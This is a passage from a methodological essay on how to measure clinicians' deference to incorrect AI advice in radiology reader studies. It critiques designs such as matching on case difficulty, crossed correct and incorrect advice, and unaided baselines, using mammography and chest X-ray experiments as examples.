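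Some readers may also follow an AI mark without believing it. Two of the radiologists said that in practice they would feel compelled to recommend follow-up for a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm, because of the legal risk. That would still be deference, but a laboratory study with a control arm may not detect it, because readers face no legal risk on test cases.

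### Readers who disagree with themselves

In any study that compares two readings by the same person, some changes of mind would have happened without AI. This rereading noise especially affects counts of individual changes.

Alberdi and colleagues examined the noise in the trial that preceded their own experiment. Each reader had judged every case once with the program's marks and once without, at least a week apart and in random order. In about 28% of the pairs, the reader made a different decision about recall the second time the case came up. This is not a pure measure of noise, because the marks were present for one of the two readings and must have caused some of the changes. Alberdi and colleagues found, for example, that when readers had been unsure about a normal case without the marks, they tended to move closer to the right answer with them. They also say that they cannot rule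 out random variation as the cause of the changes they saw. (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini later reanalysed the trial using regression.)

The marks made no significant difference to average accuracy in the trial, so the changes in each direction must have roughly balanced. If exactly half of the 28% were changes from right to wrong, those changes would have occurred in 14% of all pairs. A researcher who counted only those changes and attributed them to the software would report a large harm, even though the trial found no significant average effect. Noise doesn't bias the same-case loss this way, but it makes the estimate less precise.

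The polyp experiment also indicates how large the noise can be. Obuchowski and colleagues compared observers' scores with and without the software. The correlation was 0.94 when observers gave both scores in the same sitting and 0.71 when the unaided score came from a separate session. In a second experiment, in which three radiologists looked for lung nodules on 200 chest X-rays, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.64. The software was the same in both comparisons, so the separation in time must largely explain the lower correlations. The higher ones may overstate the agreement, however, because people who have just written down a score may be reluctant to change it.

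By a rough calculation, falls of 18 and 32 points in recall are too large to be noise. The ten readers in the study by Taib and colleagues each judged 14 missed cancers, which makes 140 pairs of readings. If 28% of the decisions changed at random, with either direction equally likely, the net change would usually be within 9 points of zero. Even if half of them changed, because these cases were harder than average, it would usually be within 12 points. A consistent shift between the rounds could still explain the falls, because it would move most readers in the same direction.

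In the aneurysm study, each group of three readers produced only 30 pairs on the false alarms, so the corresponding range is about 19 points, or 25 if half of the ratings changed. The inexperienced readers' use of the lowest rating fell by 40 points, which is too much for noise of this kind, but noise could explain the 13-point fall among the moderately experienced readers. These ranges are calculated as if every pair were independent, and they would be wider if individual readers tended to change in the same direction from case to case.

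Having readers judge the cases twice without AI would measure both the noise and the order effect, because the changes between those two readings show how often readers would have changed their minds anyway. If 14% of answers went from right to wrong between two unaided readings, and 20% did so between an unaided and an aided reading, only the extra 6 points would be evidence that the AI did harm.

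Taib and colleagues could have added such a session by randomly assigning half of their readers to repeat the test without AI after six weeks. If those readers had also recalled fewer women the second time, the change would not have been due to the program. But with only five readers in each half, differences between readers would have made the comparison imprecise.

Alternatively, all ten readers could have returned for a third round without AI. If they had been growing steadily stricter, their sensitivity on the missed cancers would have fallen below 39%. If the program had caused the drop, sensitivity should have recovered to about 71%. If readers had become stricter only once, after the first round, sensitivity would have stayed at about 39%. At the median reading times that AuntMinnie gives, rereading the 60 mammograms would have taken each reader about half an hour.

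## Matching and statistical adjustment for difficulty

Researchers can compare cases the AI got wrong with equally hard cases it got right, instead of comparing aided with unaided readings of the same cases. How well this works depends on how well they can measure each case's difficulty.

### Comparing cases of equal difficulty

In matching, researchers pair each AI-wrong case with an AI-right case that unaided readers found about as hard, and drop cases without a match. In stratification, they sort all cases into bands of difficulty and compare AI-wrong with AI-right cases within each band. In regression, they fit an equation that predicts whether a reading is correct from the case's difficulty and whether the AI was right.

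In the invented set of 1,000 cancers described earlier, where readers ignored the software, comparing only cancers of the same difficulty would have reduced the 21-point gap to zero.

Even perfect matching doesn't isolate the harm from incorrect AI output. It removes only the difference in unaided performance between the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. The difference that remains with AI assistance still combines readers' gain on the first group with their loss on the second.

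Cases that are equally hard may also differ in how easily advice sways readers. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an unaided accuracy of 51% both for non-experts on an art task and for professionals on a dermatology task. Misleading AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 points among the non-experts and 7 points among the professionals. The comparison is loose because the people and tasks differed, but it shows that unaided accuracy alone doesn't determine how much misleading advice lowers accuracy.

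The measure of difficulty should come from people who have not seen the AI's output on those cases. If researchers used aided readings, a cancer that readers missed because the AI had left it unmarked would count as a hard case, and adjusting for difficulty would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. The people should have training similar to that of the study's readers, but they should not be the experts who set the reference standard, because that would make the measure circular.

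Researchers also need to match cancers and normal cases separately, since a cautious reader gets more cancers right but more normal cases wrong. Recording where readers saw something suspicious also helps. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, went back to the paper reports from the British trial of R2 ImageChecker and found that 13.5% of the recalls of women with less obvious cancers were for something other than the cancer. Counting those recalls as correct makes the cancers look easier to detect than they were.

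Sometimes there are too few suitable partners. In the same trial, Povyakalo and colleagues classed 15 of the 60 cancers as difficult because at least half of the readers missed them without the software. The software had correctly marked only 4 of those 15. A researcher who wanted a separate partner for each of the other 11 could therefore match at most 4 of them, and would have to discard the rest or compare them with easier cases.

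### Why aided readings are not enough

Suppose that every reading in a study is aided and that each case has one AI output, the same for all readers. A simple model of accuracy is:

P(reader j is right on case i) = skill(j) + ease(i) + b × wrong(i)

Here wrong(i) is 1 if the AI was wrong on case i and 0 if it was right, and b is the effect of wrong output compared with right output. Suppose that readers of average skill get an AI-wrong case right 40% of the time. They might have got it right 60% of the time with correct output, in which case the wrong output lowered their accuracy by 20 percentage points. Their accuracy might also have been 40% whatever the output. Both explanations predict the same readings, and recruiting more readers can't show which is true, because no reader sees the case with any other output.

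Statisticians often deal with unmeasured differences between groups by giving each group its own constant, called a fixed effect. *The Impact of Unmeasured Within- and Between-Cluster Confounding* (2020) explains that these constants absorb every difference between groups. In a reader study the groups are the cases, which differ both in difficulty and in whether the AI was right. The constants absorb both, so b cannot be estimated.

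A random intercept for each case produces an estimate of b but does not remove the confounding. The model assumes that the ease of every case is drawn from a single distribution unrelated to whether the AI was right. This is the disputed assumption that AI-wrong and AI-right cases are equally hard. The random intercept does make the standard errors more realistic, because it accounts for the fact that readings of the same case tend to agree. *Comparing multilevel and fixed effect approaches in the generalized linear model setting* (2024) calls the bias from this kind of confounding a well-known drawback of such models.

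*Omitted covariates bias and finite mixtures of regression models for longitudinal responses* (2026) describes a correction that Yair Mundlak proposed in 1978. The correction lets the random intercept depend on the explanatory variables, usually through each variable's average within a group. This works for a variable that changes within the group, but the AI's correctness is the same in every reading of a case. Its average within the case therefore equals the variable itself, and the model can't estimate separate effects for the two.

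Adding a measure of difficulty to the statistical model is an improvement, because the researcher then has to assume only that cases the AI got wrong are as hard as cases it got right with the same measured difficulty. Whether this is true depends on how good the measure is.

Unaided readings of the same cases remove the need for that assumption. Let aided(i, j) be 1 if reader j saw the AI's output for case i and 0 otherwise:

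P(reader j is right on case i) = skill(j) + ease(i) + g × aided(i, j) + d × aided(i, j) × wrong(i)

Each case can now have its own fixed effect, because some readings of it are aided and others are not. The coefficient g is the gain on AI-right cases. On AI-wrong cases, seeing the AI changes accuracy by g + d, so the same-case loss is −(g + d). The term with coefficient d is called an interaction, because it measures how the effect of seeing the AI depends on whether the AI is right. In the respiratory failure study by Jabbour and colleagues, g was 5 points and the loss was 12 points, so d was −17 points.

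Other studies report the quantities needed for the model but do not fit it. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points after they saw the AI's feedback when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, so d was about −18 points. Among students, d was about −23 points.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested for over-reliance in the same way, on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was correct and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was incorrect. The interaction is again negative, at −12 points, but accuracy did not measurably fall where the AI was incorrect. Harm depends on the sum of g and d, so a negative interaction alone is not evidence of it.

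The interaction still compares different cases, even though each of its two parts compares readings of the same cases. Correct advice can raise accuracy by at most 5 percentage points on a case that 95% of readers get right alone, but by much more on a harder one. If the AI-wrong cases are harder, d partly reflects this difference in room for improvement.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed readings of 324 chest X-ray cases by 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100, with and without AI. The radiologists' error was the distance between their estimate and the average estimate of five specialists. When the AI's error was under 20 points, seeing its output reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When the AI was off by more than 80 points,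 seeing its output increased their error by 16.8 points, although this figure comes from only 371 readings.

Each of those figures is a fair estimate of the AI's effect on the cases concerned, because the researchers randomised which readings were aided. But Yu and colleagues write that they could not separate the AI's accuracy from the characteristics of the patient's case, and they suggest showing radiologists artificially set predictions instead.

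### Matching on a noisy score

Researchers can only estimate a case's difficulty from a limited number of readings, so some cases look easier or harder than they are because of who happened to read them and how carefully. Matching on these estimates can create a gap that looks like deference.

Suppose true unaided accuracy averages 0.50 on AI-wrong cases and 0.85 on AI-right cases, and readers ignore the AI. The researchers estimate each case's unaided accuracy with a reliability of 0.6, so within each group, 60% of the variation in the estimates comes from real differences between cases and 40% from chance. They then pair an AI-wrong case with an AI-right case, both with an estimated accuracy of 0.70.

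An observed accuracy of 0.70 is unusually high for an AI-wrong case, so the case probably benefited from some luck. It is unusually low for an AI-right case, which was probably unlucky. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, give a formula by the psychometrician Truman Kelley for estimating an examinee's true score on a test. It applies equally well to cases, with readers in place of test questions:

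expected true accuracy = (1 − reliability) × group average + reliability × observed accuracy

For the matched pair, this gives:

- AI-wrong case: 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.62
- AI-right case: 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.76

When new readers judge many such pairs with the AI, they will score about 62% on the AI-wrong cases and 76% on the AI-right cases. The researchers will see a 14-point gap between cases they believe to be equally hard and will probably attribute it to the AI, although every reader ignored the AI. The gap comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones.

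The false gap equals the difference between the group averages multiplied by one minus the reliability (0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14). Neither closer matching nor more cases will reduce it, and more cases make it more likely to be statistically significant. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* also points out this danger.

Using more readers per case reduces the false gap. If eight readers gave a reliability of 0.6, 32 similar readers would give about 0.86, and the gap would shrink to 5 points.

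Regression has the same weakness. With these numbers, a linear regression that adjusts for observed difficulty would also estimate a 14-point loss from wrong output. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* found the same problem in simulations of genetic studies. Error in measuring a confounder biased the estimated effect of an exposure even when the exposure was measured perfectly. The bias exaggerated the effect if the exposure and the confounder tended to occur together and pushed the outcome in the same direction, as AI errors and difficulty usually do.

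Matching can bias even a study that has a good control arm. Without matching, the researchers in the example would find that readers scored 50% on the AI-wrong cases both with and without the AI, and would correctly report no loss. If they first selected cases with an observed unaided accuracy of 70%, and used those same readings as the baseline, accuracy with the AI would seem to fall by 8 points on the AI-wrong cases and rise by 6 on the AI-right ones. *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis* (2022) proves more generally that if two groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment, comparing their changes is unbiased, and matching them on their earlier outcomes introduces a bias.

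The remedy is to use separate readers for matching. One group judges the cases without AI, and the researchers use its answers to choose the pairs. A second group judges the chosen cases without AI to supply the baseline, and a third judges them with AI. In the example, the second and third groups would both score about 62% and 76%, so the researchers would see that the pairs had never been equally hard and that the AI had made no difference. They can measure the remaining difference in difficulty and subtract it.

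If there are too few readers for this, researchers can match on the expected true accuracy from Kelley's formula. For example, they would pair an AI-wrong case with an observed accuracy of 0.82 with an AI-right case at 0.58, since both have an expected true accuracy of 0.69. But this works only if their reliability estimate is right.

Yu and colleagues applied the same principle to readers instead of cases. To test whether AI helps weaker radiologists more, they measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the benefit from AI on another. Skill did not significantly predict benefit across all findings together. When they repeated the analysis with the same cases for both measurements, each extra point of unaided error seemed to bring 0.36 points of extra benefit. This relation was highly significant, but it came from radiologists who had been unlucky without AI and did better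 the next time.

*Dangers of residual confounding* suggests a check that needs no new data, in which researchers match cases on aided accuracy and compare their unaided accuracy. If wrong AI output had lowered aided accuracy, the AI-wrong cases should have higher unaided accuracy than the AI-correct cases they were matched with. If theirs is lower, measurement noise must explain at least part of the original gap, since the AI can't have affected readings made without it.

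### Strong and weak readers in the mammography trial

Povyakalo and colleagues suspected that the British trial of R2 ImageChecker showed no average effect because the program had opposite effects on different readers and cancers. The trial was well suited to regression analysis because every reader had judged every cancer both with and without the program's marks.

They measured difficulty and ability from the readings made without the marks. A cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it. A reader's ability was their sensitivity minus their false-alarm rate, and it ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. They fitted two logistic regressions, one to the unaided readings and one to the aided readings, each predicting the probability that a reader of a given ability would recall a cancer of a given difficulty. They estimated the program's effect as the difference between the two predictions.

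The marks seemed to help weaker readers and hinder stronger ones. Among the 44 less able readers, sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most able, sensitivity for the 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). Because the first group was much larger, the rise amounts to about 32 more correct decisions and the fall to about 13 fewer.

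Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Povyakalo and colleagues used the same unaided readings to identify the six ablest readers and to set the baseline. Some of the six probably ranked that high partly by luck, and would have done worse on a second reading even without the program. Without the marks, the six found 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 31% for all 50 readers. If that advantage had been entirely luck, rereading alone would be expected to lower their rate by about 10 points. It was probably not all luck, since the ability score drew on all 180 cases, but chance could explain a substantial part of the 14.5-point fall.

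Another weakness is how the groups were divided. Povyakalo and colleagues, who describe the analysis as exploratory, chose the ability cut-off of 0.65 after looking at a plot of the estimated effects, because it separated the readers who seemed to be helped from those who seemed to be harmed. Choosing a cut-off this way tends to exaggerate the contrast between the groups, and the confidence intervals don't account for that.

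They considered regression to the mean but dismissed it because ability and unaided sensitivity were not significantly correlated (p = 0.08). With 50 readers, a p-value of 0.08 is poor evidence that no correlation exists. Sensitivity is also one of the two components of the ability score, so chance variation in sensitivity must affect the score too.

Alberdi and colleagues handled the problem better in their 2008 analysis of the same trial by averaging ability and difficulty over the aided and unaided readings, so that luck in either condition counted equally. They still found that correct marks helped the less able readers and hindered the most able 10–20% on features of moderate difficulty, so the pattern is probably not just noise. However, because the averages include the aided readings, any effect of the program also enters the measures of ability and difficulty.

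It is less clear that the stronger readers deferred to the program. The 2008 regression covered only cancer features that the program had marked correctly, and deferring to those marks should have helped. In the 2013 analysis, too, the largest estimated loss for stronger readers was on correctly marked cancers (43 points, at the top of the ability range), compared with at most 16 points on other cancers. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the marks may distract stronger readers, and that these readers may learn from the many false marks to be less suspicious of a doubtful feature once the program has marked it.

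The best evidence of deference in this trial does not require adjusting for difficulty. Alberdi and colleagues examined 82 signs of cancer in the 45 less obvious cases and compared how often readers called each suspicious with and without the program. The rate rose by 2.0 points for the 48 signs that the program had marked correctly and fell by 3.7 points for the other 34. Both changes were statistically significant.

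These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average across all 82 signs barely moved. The loss is also much smaller than the 18-point difference on missed cancers in the 2004 experiment, which compared separate groups of readers on a set of cases chosen for the program's errors.

### Second readers who check an AI

Adjustment can also mislead in a randomised study. Sossavi and colleagues studied double reading, in which a radiologist reviews a mammogram that a first reader has already marked. The first reader was either a commercial AI program or one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists served as second readers, and each reviewed the mammograms of all 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each second reader, the researchers randomised which women had the AI as first reader and, separately, whether the second reader was told if the first reader was AI or human.

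Final decisions were less accurate after a first read by the AI (80.8%) than after one by a human (85.0%). The researchers randomised the source of the first read, so case difficulty should be about the same in both groups. The AI made more mistakes than the radiologists, mainly false alarms, and the second readers did not correct all of the extra mistakes.

Sossavi and colleagues then asked whether second readers respond differently to AI and human first reads when both are right or both are wrong. They fitted a logistic regression that adjusted for whether the first read was correct. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI first read as after a human one. They conclude that second readers were about twice as likely to overturn an incorrect AI opinion as an incorrect human one, and that this runs contrary to the usual concern about automation bias.

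The researchers randomised who read first, but this comparison is not randomised, because the AI's and the radiologists' errors occurred naturally, on different breasts. Radiologists are likely to make errors on mammograms that radiologists find hard, so the second reader, also a radiologist, is likely to find them hard too. The AI's errors may include many that any radiologist would notice. The statistical model adjusted for breast density but for no other feature of the case.

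A modest difference in difficulty could produce the whole result. Suppose second readers ignored the first read, and were right on 40% of the breasts that a human first reader had got wrong and 57% of those the AI had got wrong. Their odds of a correct decision would be 0.67 and 1.33, a ratio of two, even though they treated human and AI reads the same way.

The AI's false alarms varied greatly in how easy they were to reject. Second readers corrected 63% of those on benign macrocalcifications (29 of 46), which are coarse calcium deposits, 46% of those on benign microcalcifications (81 of 177), and only 21% of those on benign masses (9 of 42). The odds of correction were about six times as high for macrocalcifications as for masses, although the AI was the source of both. If human first readers' false alarms were on masses more often than the AI's were, second readers would have corrected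 fewer of them for that reason alone. The paper doesn't break down human errors by type of finding.

The odds ratio of two also combines correct and incorrect first reads. In a yes-or-no decision, a second reader who disagrees with the first either corrects an error or makes a new one. The published rates of accuracy and agreement therefore imply that second readers overturned about 51% of the AI's wrong reads and 25% of the radiologists', but also about 9% of the AI's correct reads and 4% of the radiologists'. These figures are approximate because the paper's text gives an overall agreement of 86.6%, while its table of paired readings implies 84.0%.

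Second readers therefore disagreed with the AI more often than with human first readers, whether it was right or wrong. In 13 readings they dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, but they never dismissed one marked by a human first reader. They may have discounted the AI's opinion in general. Difficulty could also explain this pattern, because any cancer that a human first reader found was visible to at least one radiologist, whereas the AI may have found some that few radiologists would recognise.

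Some of the paper's other figures also differ from place to place. The odds ratio is 2.05 in the abstract and 2.14 in the results table (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 3.15), which makes no practical difference. More importantly, the abstract's figures for the AI as first reader (sensitivity 85.2%, specificity 79.5%, accuracy 80.8%) describe the final decisions, after a radiologist had reviewed the AI's marks. Alone, the AI had a sensitivity of 83.6%, a specificity of 71.5% and an accuracy of 74.0%, so someone who relied on the abstract would underestimate how many false alarms the second readers had to review.

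The researchers could adjust for difficulty with data they already have. The five radiologists who served as first readers marked all the mammograms on their own, so the share who misread a breast indicates how hard it was to read. For an error by a human first reader, the researchers would have to leave out that reader's answer, since the breast is in the comparison only because she got it wrong. With four or five readings per breast, the measure would be noisy, but it would show whether the AI's errors were easier for radiologists to spot than the human first readers' errors.

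In a randomised comparison, telling second readers whether the first reader was an AI or a human raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 42% (95% confidence interval 14% to 78%). According to the abstract, disclosing that the first reader was an AI increased corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. But those percentages and the accompanying test statistic fit 60 corrections in 440 readings without disclosure and 84 in 440 with it. That would be every reading in the study, counted by woman, with AI and human first readers combined.

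The result therefore supports disclosing the first reader's identity, but it doesn't show that knowing about the AI made radiologists more critical of it. They may have checked a named human source more carefully too. The correction rate is also a share of all readings, so it depends partly on how many errors the first reads in each group contained. To find an effect specific to the AI, the researchers would have to compare the effect of disclosure after AI first reads with its effect after human ones. Their design allows this comparison, but the paper doesn't report it.

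## Assigning correct and incorrect advice to the same case

Experimenters do not need to measure case difficulty if they choose the advice shown with each case. They prepare two versions of every case, one with correct advice and one with incorrect advice, and randomly assign each reader to one version. Some readers therefore see a case with correct advice, while others see the same case with an error the experimenters assigned.

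### Why difficulty cancels

A small version of this crossed design has four cases and two groups of readers. Group A gets correct advice on cases 1 and 2 and incorrect advice on cases 3 and 4, while group B gets the reverse. In the invented figures below, correct advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on every case and incorrect advice lowers it by 20.

| Case | Accuracy without AI | Group A | Group B |
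|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Correct advice: 90% | Incorrect advice: 60% |
| 2 | 60% | Correct advice: 70% | Incorrect advice: 40% |
| 3 | 50% | Incorrect advice: 30% | Correct advice: 60% |
| 4 | 30% | Incorrect advice: 10% | Correct advice: 40% |

Group A averages 80% with correct advice and 20% with incorrect advice, a gap of 60 points. A study of natural errors would produce the same gap if the program failed on the two hardest cases. Group B averages 50% with either kind of advice, so its gap is zero. Neither gap matches the sum of the two effects built into the example, which is 30 points. The two groups together do produce that difference, averaging 65% with correct advice and 35% with incorrect advice, because each case counts once towards each average and a hard case therefore lowers both by the same amount.

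Differences in skill between the groups cancel too. If group B were 10 points worse on every case, both averages would fall by 5 points and the difference would still be 30.

The same result follows from the regression model for aided readings in the previous section. There the effect of wrong output, b, could not be separated from the ease of the case, because every reader saw the same output. In a crossed design the advice varies between readers of the same case:

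P(reader j is right on case i) = skill(j) + ease(i) + b × wrong(i, j)

On case 1, group B's accuracy minus group A's equals b plus B's advantage in skill. On case 3, where the advice is reversed, group A's accuracy minus group B's equals b plus A's advantage in skill. Each subtraction removes the effect of the case's ease, and averaging the two results cancels the skill terms, leaving b, which is −30 points in the example.

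That figure is the total influence of the advice, which is the harm from incorrect advice plus the help from correct advice. Adding a third version of each case, without any AI, separates the two. In the example, readers would average 55% without AI, so the harm is 20 points and the help is 10. The estimates are less precise, however, because the same number of readings is divided among three versions instead of two. The experimenters also need a third group, so that each case appears in all three versions.

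The version without advice must involve no AI at all, because withheld advice can influence readers, as an unmarked mammogram can. In the respiratory failure study by Jabbour and colleagues, a second group of clinicians used a model that hid its inaccurate predictions and displayed a message that it "defers to you". These clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than clinicians did without AI. Some may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had all confirmed that it did not mean this.

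Jabbour and colleagues took their baseline from each clinician's first three cases, before introducing the model. This prevented the model from influencing the baseline, but differences between the baseline and later cases may partly reflect order effects.

### A crossed experiment with breast-imaging reports

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used the two-version design with 20 radiology residents. ChatGPT wrote 15 fictional cases as text reports without images, and two radiologists checked them and decided the correct answers. Five cases were benign, five malignant and five in between. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Risk was divided into three bands. The incorrect version's estimate fell in the wrong band and differed from the correct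 version's by 33 to 80 percentage points.

The researchers made two survey forms with opposite versions of every case and randomly gave each resident one form. Residents chose a BI-RADS category, the standard score for how suspicious a breast finding is, and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Half of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other half were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

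| Residents | Decision | Correct advice | Incorrect advice | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | Next step | 77.3% | 45.3% | 32.0 |
| Early-stage | BI-RADS category | 57.3% | 38.7% | 18.7 |
| Advanced | Next step | 90.7% | 89.3% | 1.3 |
| Advanced | BI-RADS category | 88.0% | 85.3% | 2.7 |

Case difficulty cannot explain the 32-point difference, because both percentages come from the same 15 cases. The published counts imply that five early-stage residents answered each form, so each version of a case had five early-stage readings. The forms could not be perfectly balanced with an odd number of cases, but even if one group of five had been 15 points more accurate than the other, the imbalance would have shifted the difference by only one point.

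The estimate is less precise than its published 95% confidence interval of 17.3 to 46.7 points suggests. Treating all 150 early-stage readings as independent gives that interval, but the readings came from ten people and 15 cases, and readings by the same person or of the same case tend to agree.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues base their main conclusion, that training protects against automation bias, on a different calculation. They counted a response as biased if it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, and found that the odds of a match were about 91% lower among advanced residents. This is an agreement measure like the one in the fetal ultrasound study. Early-stage residents made more mistakes even with correct advice, so some of them would probably have given the AI's wrong answer without seeing it. The table supports the conclusion better because it compares each group's results with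 correct and incorrect advice. On the next step, early-stage residents scored 32 points lower with incorrect advice than with correct advice, while advanced residents scored about one point lower. The interval for the advanced residents includes a difference of up to 11 points.

The paper also argues that residents' recommendations are easier to sway than their BI-RADS categories. When residents chose the right category despite incorrect advice, they still followed the AI to a wrong next step in 19.4% of responses. The paper reports that the reverse, a wrong category with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations.

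The totals contradict this. With incorrect advice, residents chose the right next step in 101 of 150 responses and the right category in 93, so responses with only the next step right outnumbered those with only the category right by eight. At least 18 responses (19.4% of the 93) had only the category right, so at least 26, or 17% of the 150, had only the next step right, the combination that was supposed to be rare. A comparison between versions supports the claim only weakly. Incorrect advice lowered accuracy by 16.7 points for the next step and 10.7 for the category, but the intervals overlap widely.

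On the malignant cases, early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 23 of 25 readings with correct advice and 12 of 25 with incorrect advice. The experiment had no readings without AI, so it cannot show how much of this difference was harm from the incorrect advice and how much was help from the correct advice. It would all be harm if the residents would have been right 23 times on their own, and all help if they would have been right 12 times. The BI-RADS results suggest that at least some of it was help. Even with correct advice, these residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right category, which Dusunceli Atman and colleagues take as a sign of a skill gap unrelated to the AI.

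Crossing also protects the result against mistakes in the reference standard. If the two radiologists were wrong about a case, the researchers would label its two versions the wrong way round, but they would also score the answers against the same mistaken standard. Readers who moved towards the advice would still agree with that standard more often in the version labelled correct. The difference between versions would therefore still measure influence, although the researchers would be wrong about which advice had helped. In the knee X-ray study described earlier, by contrast, changing the reference standard reclassified over-reliance as correct answers.

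### Wrong advice on 12 of 40 mammograms

In a much-cited experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues also chose which cases received incorrect advice, but they probably did not pair the same case with both correct and incorrect advice. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The system suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and the wrong category for 12 of the remaining 40.

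| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Incorrect suggestion | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

What these differences mean depends on whether each mammogram came with correct advice for some radiologists and incorrect advice for others. Later reviews describe the design differently. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, says the two percentages come from identical images, which would be true only if the advice varied in this way. Sánchez calls the experiment a within-reader comparison with strong internal validity.

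The abstract by Dratsch and colleagues describes one set of 40 mammograms with incorrect suggestions for 12. Rotating the incorrect suggestions among the mammograms would have required at least two lists, but there is no second list in the abstract or in RSNA's press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). All 27 radiologists therefore probably got wrong advice on the same 12 mammograms, though this is not explicit in either document. Some of the same researchers used a fixed arrangement in a related experiment, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), which showed every reader the same sequence of 15 mammograms with correct and incorrect suggestions.

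Sánchez's description is accurate under either interpretation, since every radiologist received both kinds of advice. But a within-reader comparison removes only the differences between readers. If the 12 mammograms were the same for every radiologist, the 60-point difference is between AI-aided performance on two different sets of images, and nobody read either set without AI.

The accuracy gap between correct and incorrect advice in Dratsch and colleagues' study is much better evidence of deference than a gap in aided accuracy from an AI's natural errors. The researchers decided which mammograms got incorrect advice, so the errors did not have to fall on the hard ones. If they picked the 12 mammograms with incorrect advice at random, only chance could have made them harder than the other 28. If unaided accuracy varied across mammograms with a standard deviation of 25 points, a random choice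 of 12 from 40 would usually leave the two sets' average unaided accuracy within about 17 points of each other. Even the gap of 37 points among very experienced radiologists is more than twice that. A deliberate choice could have produced a larger imbalance, for example if the researchers had favoured borderline images on which a wrong category would look believable.

The very experienced group's results also show that the 12 mammograms were readable. These five radiologists gave the correct category 45.5% of the time against the system's advice, and would presumably have done at least as well without it.

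Whether or not the advice was rotated, the difference in accuracy between correct and incorrect advice includes the loss of the help that correct advice gave. With correct suggestions, inexperienced radiologists scored within three points of far more experienced colleagues. The suggestions probably raised their scores, because without them they would probably have trailed further behind. RSNA stated in its release that accuracy "fell" to less than 20% when the system was wrong, but the earlier figure of almost 80% was accuracy with correct advice. Unaided accuracy on the 12 mammograms could have been well below that.

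All 27 radiologists saw the same images, but a mammogram that is routine for a very experienced radiologist may be hard for an inexperienced one. Part of the 26-point difference between the two groups on the wrongly labelled mammograms could therefore be a difference in skill that would have appeared without any advice.

### Assigned errors with an unaided baseline

Bernstein and colleagues also kept their wrong results on the same cases, but they had unaided readings of those cases. Six radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They did this in four sessions at least a month apart, the first without AI and the other three with a sham AI program. One of the researchers chose the program's label for each X-ray, "Normal" or "Abnormal". He labelled four cancers normal, eight healthy chests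 abnormal, and the other 78 X-rays correctly.

The three AI sessions used the same labels but differed in what the radiologists were told or shown. In one session, they were told that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's record, and in another, that the results would be deleted. In the third, they were again told that the results would be kept, and the program drew a box around the suspicious area whenever it reported an abnormality.

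| Session | Missed cancers (4 X-rays wrongly labelled normal) | False alarms (8 X-rays wrongly labelled abnormal) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The increases are 18 to 30 points on the cancers and 29 to 35 points on the healthy chests. Case difficulty cannot account for them, because every row describes the same X-rays. They also don't include the loss of help from correct advice, because the baseline is unaided reading.

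When AI results were kept and no box was shown, wrong labels raised radiologists' error rates by similar amounts: 35 percentage points on the AI's false alarms, to 86%, and 30 points on the cancers it missed, to 33%. The aided rates alone would have made false alarms seem far more persuasive than missed findings. They differed mainly because, without AI, radiologists already wanted a scan for half of the healthy patients but missed almost none of the four cancers.

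The unaided session always came first, as in the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, but here a general change in how readily the radiologists called patients back cannot explain the results. They sent home more patients with cancer and also called back more without it, whereas such a change would have increased only one of these errors. Boredom might have increased both, but the radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it on the correctly labelled X-rays.

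The analysis left out one radiologist who had guessed that the researchers were interested in his or her behaviour, so each figure for missed cancers rests on only 20 readings. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, which is why the baseline can be 2.7% when a single miss in 20 would be 5%. The increase amounts to roughly four to six additional misses. All six radiologists were co-authors of the paper, though they learned of the deception only after the last session.

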